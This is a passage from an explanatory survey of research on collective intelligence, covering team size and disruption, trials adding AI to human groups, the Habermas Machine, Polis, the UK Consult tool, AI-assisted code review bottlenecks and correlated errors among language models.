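The effect of adding researchers may also depend on whether they join existing teams or form new ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied 65 million papers, patents and software products. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) reports that in their study, teams of up to three people more often introduced ideas that disrupted a field, while larger teams more often developed recent, popular ideas. Small teams also drew more on older and less popular work.

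They measured disruption from later citations. Suppose *a* later papers cite a paper but none of its references, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only its references. The paper's score is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If *a* is 60 and *b* and *c* are 20 each, the score is 0.4. A high score means later researchers no longer felt they had to cite what came before.

Critics argue that the disruption score depends mechanically on how many references a paper has, and using another measure they found that large teams are *more* disruptive. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that this other measure misclassifies developmental work as disruptive, and that larger teams still produce more strongly developmental work after correcting for the number of references. Wu is defending his own earlier result, so an independent check would be more convincing.

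Wu, Wang and Evans also found that most of the difference remained when they compared the same people in small and large teams, so it doesn't just reflect who joins which. It could still reflect which problems people take to small and large teams, since some projects, such as building a particle collider, need a large one.

The work on prime gaps fits this pattern well. Zhang and Maynard each made a breakthrough alone, and Polymath developed both. If this is typical, an institution that puts all its new researchers into large teams will probably refine known ideas faster without finding many more new ones. Small teams also need resources. Two astronomers with an unfashionable idea can't test it unless someone gives them time on a telescope.

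## Experiments that add AI to human groups

A small team can gain or lose from a new member, depending on whether the extra knowledge outweighs the extra work of coordinating. Recent trials have added an AI system as the new member. Different trials measure how much a group produces in a given time, the quality of its work, or whether its members end up agreeing. A group can do well on one measure and badly on another, for example by agreeing quickly on a bad plan.

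### Combinations before chatbots

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse. In one of the studies, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%.

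A person who overrules an accurate AI can make the results worse. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrules it in 15. If the AI was wrong in 5 of those and right in the other 10, the person corrects 5 mistakes and introduces 10, so together they are right in 85 cases. Overruling helps only if the person is right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrules it. As AI improves, fewer people will meet that condition.

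Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI in them is now obsolete. In a typical study, one person received advice from a program and then made a decision. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something, and combinations of people and AI did better on those tasks.

People using a chatbot can still do worse than the chatbot alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone about 92%. The main trials on groups tested whether AI can replace a colleague. They had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so they can't show whether people added anything to it.

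### A colleague or a chatbot

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial inside a company. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side, as is common at the company. Experts scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each came from.

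| Condition | Solutions | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, which would save the company half the labour. Giving AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance in this trial. Adding a colleague for someone who already had AI raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations.

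Dell'Acqua and colleagues emphasise that pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an exceptional solution, but a pair takes up two people's time. If two people with AI work separately and each has a 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10%, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.923² = 14.8%, almost exactly the rate for pairs with AI. Lorge and Solomon recommended this comparison in 1955, and it shows little sign that people in the pairs gained from talking to each other.

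The company would still have to recognise the better of the two solutions, and AI may make people worse at that. Everyone in the trial wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time, whether alone or in pairs. Choosing at random would give 20%. People with AI still ended up with better ideas because their five ideas were better on average. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's praise made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't fully worked them out themselves, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

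AI also supplied some of the missing colleague's expertise. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. But a chatbot can supply only what commercial staff generally know, not what one of them heard from a supplier last week. Hidden-profile experiments suggest that groups most often fail to share facts of this second kind, and the Procter & Gamble trial didn't measure whether people shared them.

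Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final solution, so the chatbot might have scored nearly as well without the participants. The researchers reported in 2025 that individuals with AI spent about 16% less time on the task than individuals without it, and pairs with AI about 13% less. The published article omits these times.

### More ads per person

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, measured output more directly. They paid 2,234 people to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report, with $100 prizes for good work. Each person had 40 minutes to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, which could chat, edit the text and choose or generate pictures. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had until the end, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly, compared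 with only 57.4% of those with a human partner.

People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more ads than people with a human partner. A person with AI submitted about 5.8 ads and a human pair 7.7, so the pair still produced more in total. The trial did not test people working alone, who might also have made 5.8 ads each. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad before submitting it, while a person with AI did not need the AI's confirmation, so part of the difference may come from time spent waiting for a partner to confirm.

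On a seven-point scale, AI raised the rating of the ads' text by 0.32 and lowered the rating of their images by 0.14. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times, and found no overall difference between the two kinds of team. Their analysis suggests the better text raised the click rate by about 1%, but people clicked on only 0.14% of the ads they saw, so this amounts to about one extra click for every 70,000 views. The image result will probably become outdated first, because newer models are much better with pictures.

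People working with an AI also sent 56% more messages than people working with a human, made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves, and spent less of the conversation on small talk. Human pairs that made more small talk produced more ads, while mixed teams that did so produced fewer and worse ones. These are correlations, but they make sense, since small talk may make a human partner more willing to help and probably has no such effect on GPT-4o.

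### Better ideas that are more alike

In both trials, AI made people's work more similar. The researchers measured similarity by converting each text into numbers that represent its meaning and calculating the distances between texts. Solutions from Procter & Gamble employees with AI were more alike than those from employees without it, and Ju and Aral found the same for ad text. In their trial, teams that left more of the writing to the AI produced ads that were more typical.

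Other experiments show how strongly AI can make people's ideas alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI as more creative, but those stories were also more like each other. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) studied people who had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, nine independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

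Whether this matters depends on how many ideas an organisation collects. Suppose a company asks *n* people for an idea and uses the best one. If the ideas' quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each pair of ideas has a correlation of *r* in quality, the expected quality of the best is

μ + σ√(1 − *r*) × *E*ₙ

where *E*ₙ is the expected best of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose AI raises the average idea by 0.37σ, as it raised the average solution at Procter & Gamble, but also raises *r* from 0 to 0.3. The second figure is invented.

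| People asked | Best idea without AI | Best idea with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.37σ | +0.37σ |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.84σ | +0.28σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 2.47σ | −0.04σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.08σ | −0.16σ |

When people use AI, their ideas improve on average, but the best idea a company gets from asking a thousand of them is worse. A manager who compares employees with and without AI one at a time would see only the improvement. A shared tool can do even more harm when a group averages its estimates, because it can make people's errors correlated. By the effective-number formula, the average of a hundred estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 is only about as accurate as the average of three with independent errors.

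The trials don't show that the damage is this large. Two texts can resemble each other without being equally good, and at Procter & Gamble the gap between a participant's best and worst ideas was as wide with AI as without. The safest policy is probably to have people write down their own ideas before they use the AI. Ju and Aral recommend something similar, though their experiment didn't test it.

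### The Habermas Machine

Groups that have to settle a political question need something other than a large supply of ideas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system to help people find statements they could agree on. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair decisions come from people exchanging reasons as equals. It works as follows:

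1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a number of candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes, combines them and shows the group the winner.
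5. Each member writes a criticism of the winning statement.
6. The first model drafts new candidates using the opinions, the earlier statement and the criticisms. The system again predicts rankings and picks a winner, and the members say how far they agree with it.

The system combines rankings by the Schulze method. A candidate that beats every other in head-to-head votes wins. If there is a cycle like the one in Arrow's theorem, the method compares chains of victories, rates each chain by its weakest victory, and prefers the candidate with the strongest chains.

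This voting rule doesn't by itself favour compromise. If three of five members rank statement A first and B second, while the other two rank B first and A last, A wins three votes to two, even though everyone could have accepted B. So dissenters depend heavily on the round of criticism. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements respected the majority's position while including dissenting views, and that revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than their numbers alone would justify. In an earlier version of the system, Bakker and colleagues (2022) secretly left out some members' opinions, and those members were more likely to disagree with the result. This is good evidence that the statements reflected what people had written and weren't just generally appealing.

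Tessler and colleagues' experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, a randomly chosen participant in each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement from the same opinions the machine used. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

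People's positions also moved closer together. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, which is like a 50–50 split becoming 54–46. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. These results cover agreement and how well people liked the statements, but they don't show whether the groups reached better decisions, or reached them faster than they would have in a meeting.

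### Whose question, and why agree?

In these experiments the researchers chose the questions. Suppose a council asks residents whether it should charge drivers to enter the city centre. The machine may find a statement most of them accept, such as support for a small charge with exemptions. If the council had asked how to pay for better buses, the same residents might have agreed on a different tax and never mentioned drivers. Whoever writes the question therefore has much of the power that the agenda-setter has in Arrow's example, and a fair procedure for drafting answers does not limit that power.

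Small groups also leave out small minorities. If 2% of residents use a wheelchair, a random group of five will include at least one of them only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). The other 90% of groups could agree on a street plan that is unacceptable to wheelchair users. A larger assembly would help, though a few people among two hundred may still have little effect on the final statement.

Agreement may also be the wrong goal. On factual questions, the Zurich students' estimates converged, but their average did not reliably become more accurate. Everyone could likewise accept a statement that is no more accurate than their original views. Questions of value may have no correct answer, so agreement on them is worth more. But people can agree on a statement because it is vague. The high ratings for clarity and informativeness are some evidence against this, though an official would still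 learn more from a statement published with the remaining objections.

Participants also never speak to one another. They write to a machine and read what it writes based on everyone's opinions. This prevents interruptions and keeps anyone from dominating the discussion, but participants can't ask each other why they hold their views. Habermas, after whom the machine is named, thought that exchanging reasons was what made a decision legitimate, so the machine leaves out much of what he cared about.

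Later work has mostly examined how people should use such systems. Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud (2025) see them as useful for discovering possible common ground but warn against letting them make binding decisions. That seems right, because people's preferences depend on how and when they are asked. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation are hard to achieve together. In a later essay, Tessler and colleagues say they think AI mediation could ease this conflict, but that this needs much more research.

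Public acceptance may be a more immediate obstacle. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberation with and without AI to 1,850 people in Germany. People were less willing to take part when AI would run the discussion, and expected the discussion to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, AI will help find common ground only among those who take part. Respondents were judging a description, though, and people who try such tools in real public consultations may feel differently.

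### Conversational swarms

The Habermas Machine replaces conversation with writing, whereas conversational swarm intelligence is meant to let hundreds of people talk at once. In a 20-minute discussion among 240 people, each person can speak for an average of five seconds. In groups of five, each gets four minutes, but nobody hears what the other groups say.

*Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a system that tries to avoid this trade-off. It divides a large group into rooms of about four to seven people and puts an AI agent in each. The agent summarises its room's discussion and passes the main points to agents in other rooms, which raise them there as a participant would. Good arguments can then spread between rooms, while a domineering speaker directly affects only one room. Louis Rosenberg runs Unanimous AI, which sells the system. The company's staff took part in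 most of the published studies, some of them with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

In a 2023 study, about 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. The average individual was off by 55%, the average of their separate estimates by 25%, and the swarm, in which AI agents carried opinions between small rooms of people, by 12%. This is only one kind of question, and discussion can improve estimates without AI. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had them discuss some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. So the gumball result could come from splitting people into small rooms, with the AI agents adding nothing. The agents could even make estimates worse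 by spreading the same mistake to every room.

In another study, groups of 35 people took an IQ test together. The swarm scored 128, compared with 100 for the typical member and 115 for a conventional way of combining the members' answers. Rosenberg argues that collective intelligence should aim to outperform every participant, not just the typical one. The swarm may not have met that standard, because the best of 35 people drawn at random from the general population would be expected to have an IQ of about 132. It still has a practical advantage, since the group doesn't need to know in advance who its best member is.

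The remaining studies provide less evidence about quality. People in groups of 75 preferred brainstorming in a swarm to using a single chat room, but this measures how they felt, and one room of 75 is a very weak baseline. Groups of 25 sports fans, helped by agents that supplied baseball statistics, picked fantasy teams that finished at the 73rd percentile, while the fans' own teams averaged the 50th. Most of the fans (87%) said the agents' information had improved their decisions. The comparison between teams can't separate the effect of the statistics from the effect of the swarm.

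Rosenberg also claims that swarms reach decisions quickly, but his chapter doesn't compare their speed with that of other methods. Five-second turns are a problem for large meetings, and AI agents that carry points between rooms are a plausible solution. Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes AI as a go-between for separate groups working on public policy, and says the idea still needs testing. A convincing test would compare groups in small rooms with and without the agents, give both a range of hard problems, and have someone other than the vendor score the answers and time the discussions.

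## AI decision support in working firms and governments

AI decision support is the use of AI to gather and summarise information, forecast, draft or recommend for people who keep the formal power to decide. Most trials of AI in human groups end when the participants hand in their work, but in a firm or ministry someone then has to check, approve and use it. AI makes the whole institution faster only if these later steps can keep up.

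### A company that doubled its output

Software companies provide some of the best measurements, because their systems record who wrote each change and when. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double their productivity by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

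*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably caused only part of this rise. To estimate its share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then divided that change by the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. The main estimate for April 2026 was a factor of 1.46. Output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The later gain is less certain because productive developers also accumulate more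 AI-written code.

Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These figures may understate a gain that grows over time. So there is fairly good evidence that AI raised output, but much weaker evidence that AI alone doubled it.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The added code may still be wordier or less useful, but the study could not measure this.

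The conditions were also unusually favourable. The company set no limit on AI use, and spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, so institutions that run mostly on old systems may benefit less.

### The queue for review

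The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company turned to AI reviewers:

| | Before the increase | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
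| Time within which 90% of those with a written human review were finished | 63 hours | 73 hours |

The company's throughput per developer roughly doubled, but latency got worse for changes that a person read and commented on. Latency for these changes (last row) peaked near 114 hours before falling to 73, still higher than before. For all merged changes together, latency peaked near 66 hours and then fell, which He and colleagues attribute to more changes skipping careful human review.

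Whether this did any harm depends on how good the AI reviewers are. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes relative to other follow-up work. This reasonably suggests that quality did not collapse, but these measures would not detect a fault that appears a year later or code that nobody at the company understands. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code.

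Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

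*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. They also closed faster than other pull requests. But at the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to a merge. The difference makes sense if AI-written work moves quickly only when people approve it without reading it.

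### From code to releases

More merged changes do not necessarily lead to more products that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

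Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity shows what that implies. If *A* is the work AI speeds up, *H* is the remaining human work, and both start at 1 with equal weight, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

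Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, while *H* stays at 1 raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of *A* would raise it by only 26%. This assumes equal weights, and a smaller human share would allow a bigger gain. But the formula behaves much like Amdahl's calculation, and it shows how nearly tripling coding could produce only a third more software.

The two studies' results can be reconciled. The 46% gain in pull requests falls between the 180% gain in coding and the 30% gain in releases, as one would expect, because pull requests come after coding and before release. He et al. had no data on releases or customers.

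The remaining limit is demand. In four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. This suggests that many software firms will find it harder to win customers than to write code. Some of the new apps could still be useful, since people have limited time for apps and may be using them in place of worse ones.

### Adoption and profits

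Broader company surveys show a similar gap between individual and company-wide results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. The survey, run in May and June 2026, had 1,719 respondents from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among organisations using AI, 44% were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. But ITPro reports that only 37% of respondents saw any effect on their organisation's earnings, the same share as the year before.

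McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in reporting that firms have bought the technology and need help to profit from it. The survey also relies on what respondents believe about their employers. Because its question about earnings was yes-or-no, the survey can't measure whether AI's effect on earnings grew at companies that already had one.

Profit is a poor measure of institutional speed. If every company in an industry halves the time it takes to answer customers, competition may pass most of the benefit to the customers, and profits may not change. A flat 37% could therefore mean either that organisations haven't become faster or that they all have. Finding out which is true would require companies to report how long they take to approve a product or settle a claim.

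AI agents were also still rare in most kinds of work. Of all respondents, 12% said their organisations were scaling them in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The software company is therefore an early and unusual case, and its experience doesn't show that a typical firm has already been through the same change.

### Sorting replies to public consultations

Governments have fewer records of output to count, but some have published evaluations of AI that reads replies to public consultations. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, an in-house development team, built a tool called Consult, which works in three steps:

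1. The tool reads the responses and proposes a list of common themes for each question.
2. The officials running the consultation edit the list and approve it.
3. A language model decides which of the approved themes appear in each response.

Officials then use the totals, along with other evidence, to write recommendations. The AI sorts opinions and has no formal say in the policy.

The evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score. For a single response, this is twice the number of themes that Consult and a reviewer both chose, divided by the number Consult chose plus the number the reviewer chose. If Consult picks A and B and the reviewer picks A, B and C, the score is (2 × 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.8.

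| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| England and Wales, water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Department for Work and Pensions, benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish result comes from *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), and the water result comes from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The benefits result comes from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). In the benefits consultation, reviewers left the tool's choices unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical answers for only 65%. The Incubator for AI concluded that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

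The evidence doesn't quite show that, because the reviewers saw Consult's choices first and edited them. Two people who correct the same draft often end up further from each other than from the draft, even if the draft is mediocre. If each of two reviewers independently left 73% of responses alone, both would leave the same response alone only 53% of the time, so 65% agreement between them is unsurprising. Busy reviewers may also accept a doubtful choice that they wouldn't have made themselves.

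The government's announcement about the water consultation also makes a comparison that flatters Consult, because it gives Consult two chances to agree and the expert groups only one. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. If a third group had a 55% chance of agreeing with each of those two, and the chances were independent, it would agree with at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²).

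In the benefits evaluation, Consult's scores on replies from an organised campaign were about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. The evaluation treats the two rounds together as encouraging but doesn't explain the jump. Since the score nearly doubled on the same kind of material, it must depend heavily on how people carry out the review.

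In a blind test, people code the responses without seeing the AI's answers, so those answers cannot influence them. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes both blind and non-blind tests of a different tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute, and concludes that it is accurate. Google, which supplies the underlying models, cites accuracy of up to 90% on "various measures", but this is a best case and a poor guide to typical performance.

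### Themes that nobody listed

Getting the list of themes right probably matters more than sorting responses into it. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers marked 14% of responses as containing something the list lacked. They used the "Other" label 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's longer list before the tool condensed it. Settling the list most needed human judgement and was also the hardest step to speed up, because reviewers wanted to influence it but found the work demanding and slow.

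In the later benefits consultation, reviewers found no suitable theme for only 4.5% of responses, and the rate was almost the same for people with and without a disability. This is an improvement, but counting how many responses fit the list of themes is a better test for common opinions than for rare facts. If three people out of 50,000 point out that a proposed reservoir would cut off a village's only road, the ranking of themes will hardly change. It therefore helps that the Department for Transport's tool also looks for rare themes, called "golden insights", according to Highways Magazine.

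The UK government plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. Reading a random sample will catch a theme that the tool often gets wrong, but if only three responses contain a warning, a random 5% sample has only a 14% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.95³). Officials could reduce the risk of missing such warnings by also reading the responses that fit the tool's list of themes worst.

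### Hours saved and days elapsed

Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water consultation in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government says this helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, but doesn't say how long the decision would have taken otherwise.

Sorting seems to have been a small part of the process, judging by the dates. The Independent Water Commission's *Call for Evidence* (2025) closed on 23 April, and the commission published its final summary of responses 89 days later, on 21 July (Independent Water Commission, 2025). Experts also read the responses from major organisations themselves. After publication, the two governments still had to respond and consult on the proposals, including possible legislation, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission for Water*.

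The government estimates that Consult could save 75,000 days of staff time a year. Across 600 consultations, that is an average of 125 working days each. With a team of ten, an average consultation might therefore finish two and a half weeks sooner if nothing else held it up. For a very large consultation, the saving could be months.

The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, TransportXtra reports. The department also estimates savings of up to £4 million a year, but these are "opportunity cost" savings, meaning staff time freed for other work. All these figures measure staff time or the time taken to process responses, not how much sooner ministers made decisions. The government has a principle of publishing its response to a consultation within 12 weeks, so a simple test would be to compare how often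 departments met it before and after they adopted the tools.

Governments sometimes act before the analysis is finished. Ministers introduced a bill to cut disability benefits on 18 June 2025, twelve days before the benefits consultation closed. They dropped its most disputed clause on 1 July, during a rebellion by their own members of parliament. Sorting the responses faster could not have changed either date.

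### Polis

Consult summarises what people have already written, while Polis, an open-source platform, also lets them react to each other. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike. To find statements that every group supports, it estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together.

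Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, 74 of the 100 people support it, but Polis multiplies the two rates and gives it a score of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 65% of each group supports has only 65 supporters, but scores 0.65² = 0.42. Polis therefore favours compromise more directly than the voting rule in the Habermas Machine does. An error rate can't be calculated, because no outside fact determines which statement should win.

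Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants voted for about a month, officials then questioned Uber and taxi representatives in public, and the government adopted new rules in 2016. Polis found points of agreement quickly, but officials were free to ignore them and needed months to turn them into law.

Language models now help read public proposals. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to propose and vote on about 4,000 ideas for its future. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise them. More than 2,000 of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. This level of agreement is encouraging, but local leaders still had to choose because they couldn't fund 2,000 ideas at once, and the votes didn't show which ideas people would give up for others.

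### AI-written Community Notes

Choosing is the part that X's Community Notes leaves to people. Volunteers on the social network write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Its main formula predicts a person's rating of a note as

μ + *i*(person) + *i*(note) + *f*(person) × *f*(note)

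Here μ is the average rating, *i*(person) measures how generous the rater is, and the last term measures how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*(note), measures the note's appeal across viewpoints, and it normally has to reach about 0.4 for X to show the note. A note that one political side loves and the other hates gets most of its support through the last term, so its *i*(note) stays too low for X to show it.

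In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI programs write Community Notes, which people still rate. The share of AI notes that people accept does not measure their accuracy, because a false note can persuade both sides and one side can reject a true note that annoys them.

Thomas Renault and colleagues (2024) found that a note cut further reposts of a misleading post by almost half, but that notes often came too late to stop much of the spread. AI can draft a note within minutes, but the note must then wait for raters. If a note takes three hours to write and twelve to collect enough ratings, instant writing would reduce the total from 15 hours to 12. If AI also tripled the number of notes while the number of raters stayed the same, each note would wait longer for its ratings and could easily appear later than before. The raters would be in the same position as the software company's reviewers,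 and X could shorten the queue in the same way, by letting AI do some of the rating. A published note would then no longer be evidence that people who usually disagree had both accepted it.

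## Organisations made of AI agents

An agent organisation is a set of AI agents that divide a task, exchange messages and combine their results. Each agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a file system or a search engine. Community Notes would become an agent organisation if AI programs both wrote and rated the notes, and no note would then have to wait for a human volunteer. Agent organisations are easier to study than human institutions because researchers can repeat a task with a different number of agents.

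### DeepMind's multi-agent pathway

Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AGI systems as one possible route to ASI, the level at which a system outperforms large groups of human experts. A very large group might reach that level even if no member thought much better than one person.

Developers can copy an AI system along with everything in its memory, which a firm can't do with an experienced employee. An organisation that needs a hundred specialists can train one, start a hundred copies and halt them when the work is done. Copies of one model can also learn directly from each other, by replaying each other's recorded experience or by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each copy. Human researchers take years to train, but Genewein and colleagues think someone with enough computers could make a group of AI researchers about 20 times as large within hours by postponing other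 work, or within weeks by installing new machines.

A single system could direct a group of AI agents, since copies can report to it in far more detail than human employees can report to a manager. Or the agents could trade with each other, using auctions and prices to allocate tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect different arrangements to suit different situations.

Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question how much more, if anything, the copies can gain from each other when they differ only in their instructions and the material they are given to read. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's agent groups is often superficial, and that the gains often come from parallel work alone.

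In Hong and Page's model, ten copies of the best problem solver do no better than one, because they all get stuck at the same point. Unlike these problem solvers, a language model can give different answers on different attempts, but a hundred attempts may still contain the same mistake.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Mixing models from different companies seems to protect an organisation from shared mistakes less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random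 choice.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern holds as models improve, consulting several of them will become a weaker safeguard against the errors that remain.

Shared mistakes also affect how well agents can check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise the right answers to questions it had got wrong.

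We can't work out from these percentages how many independent models a group is worth. Any model is prone to some wrong answers, and some apparent errors may be faults in the answer key. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement on a question with how often other models choose that question's wrong answers. It also counts the questions that only one of the pair gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions, 12 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 12. They agree on 75% of the questions they both miss, but comparing their answers would still reveal a disagreement on 19 of the 28 questions that at least one of them misses.

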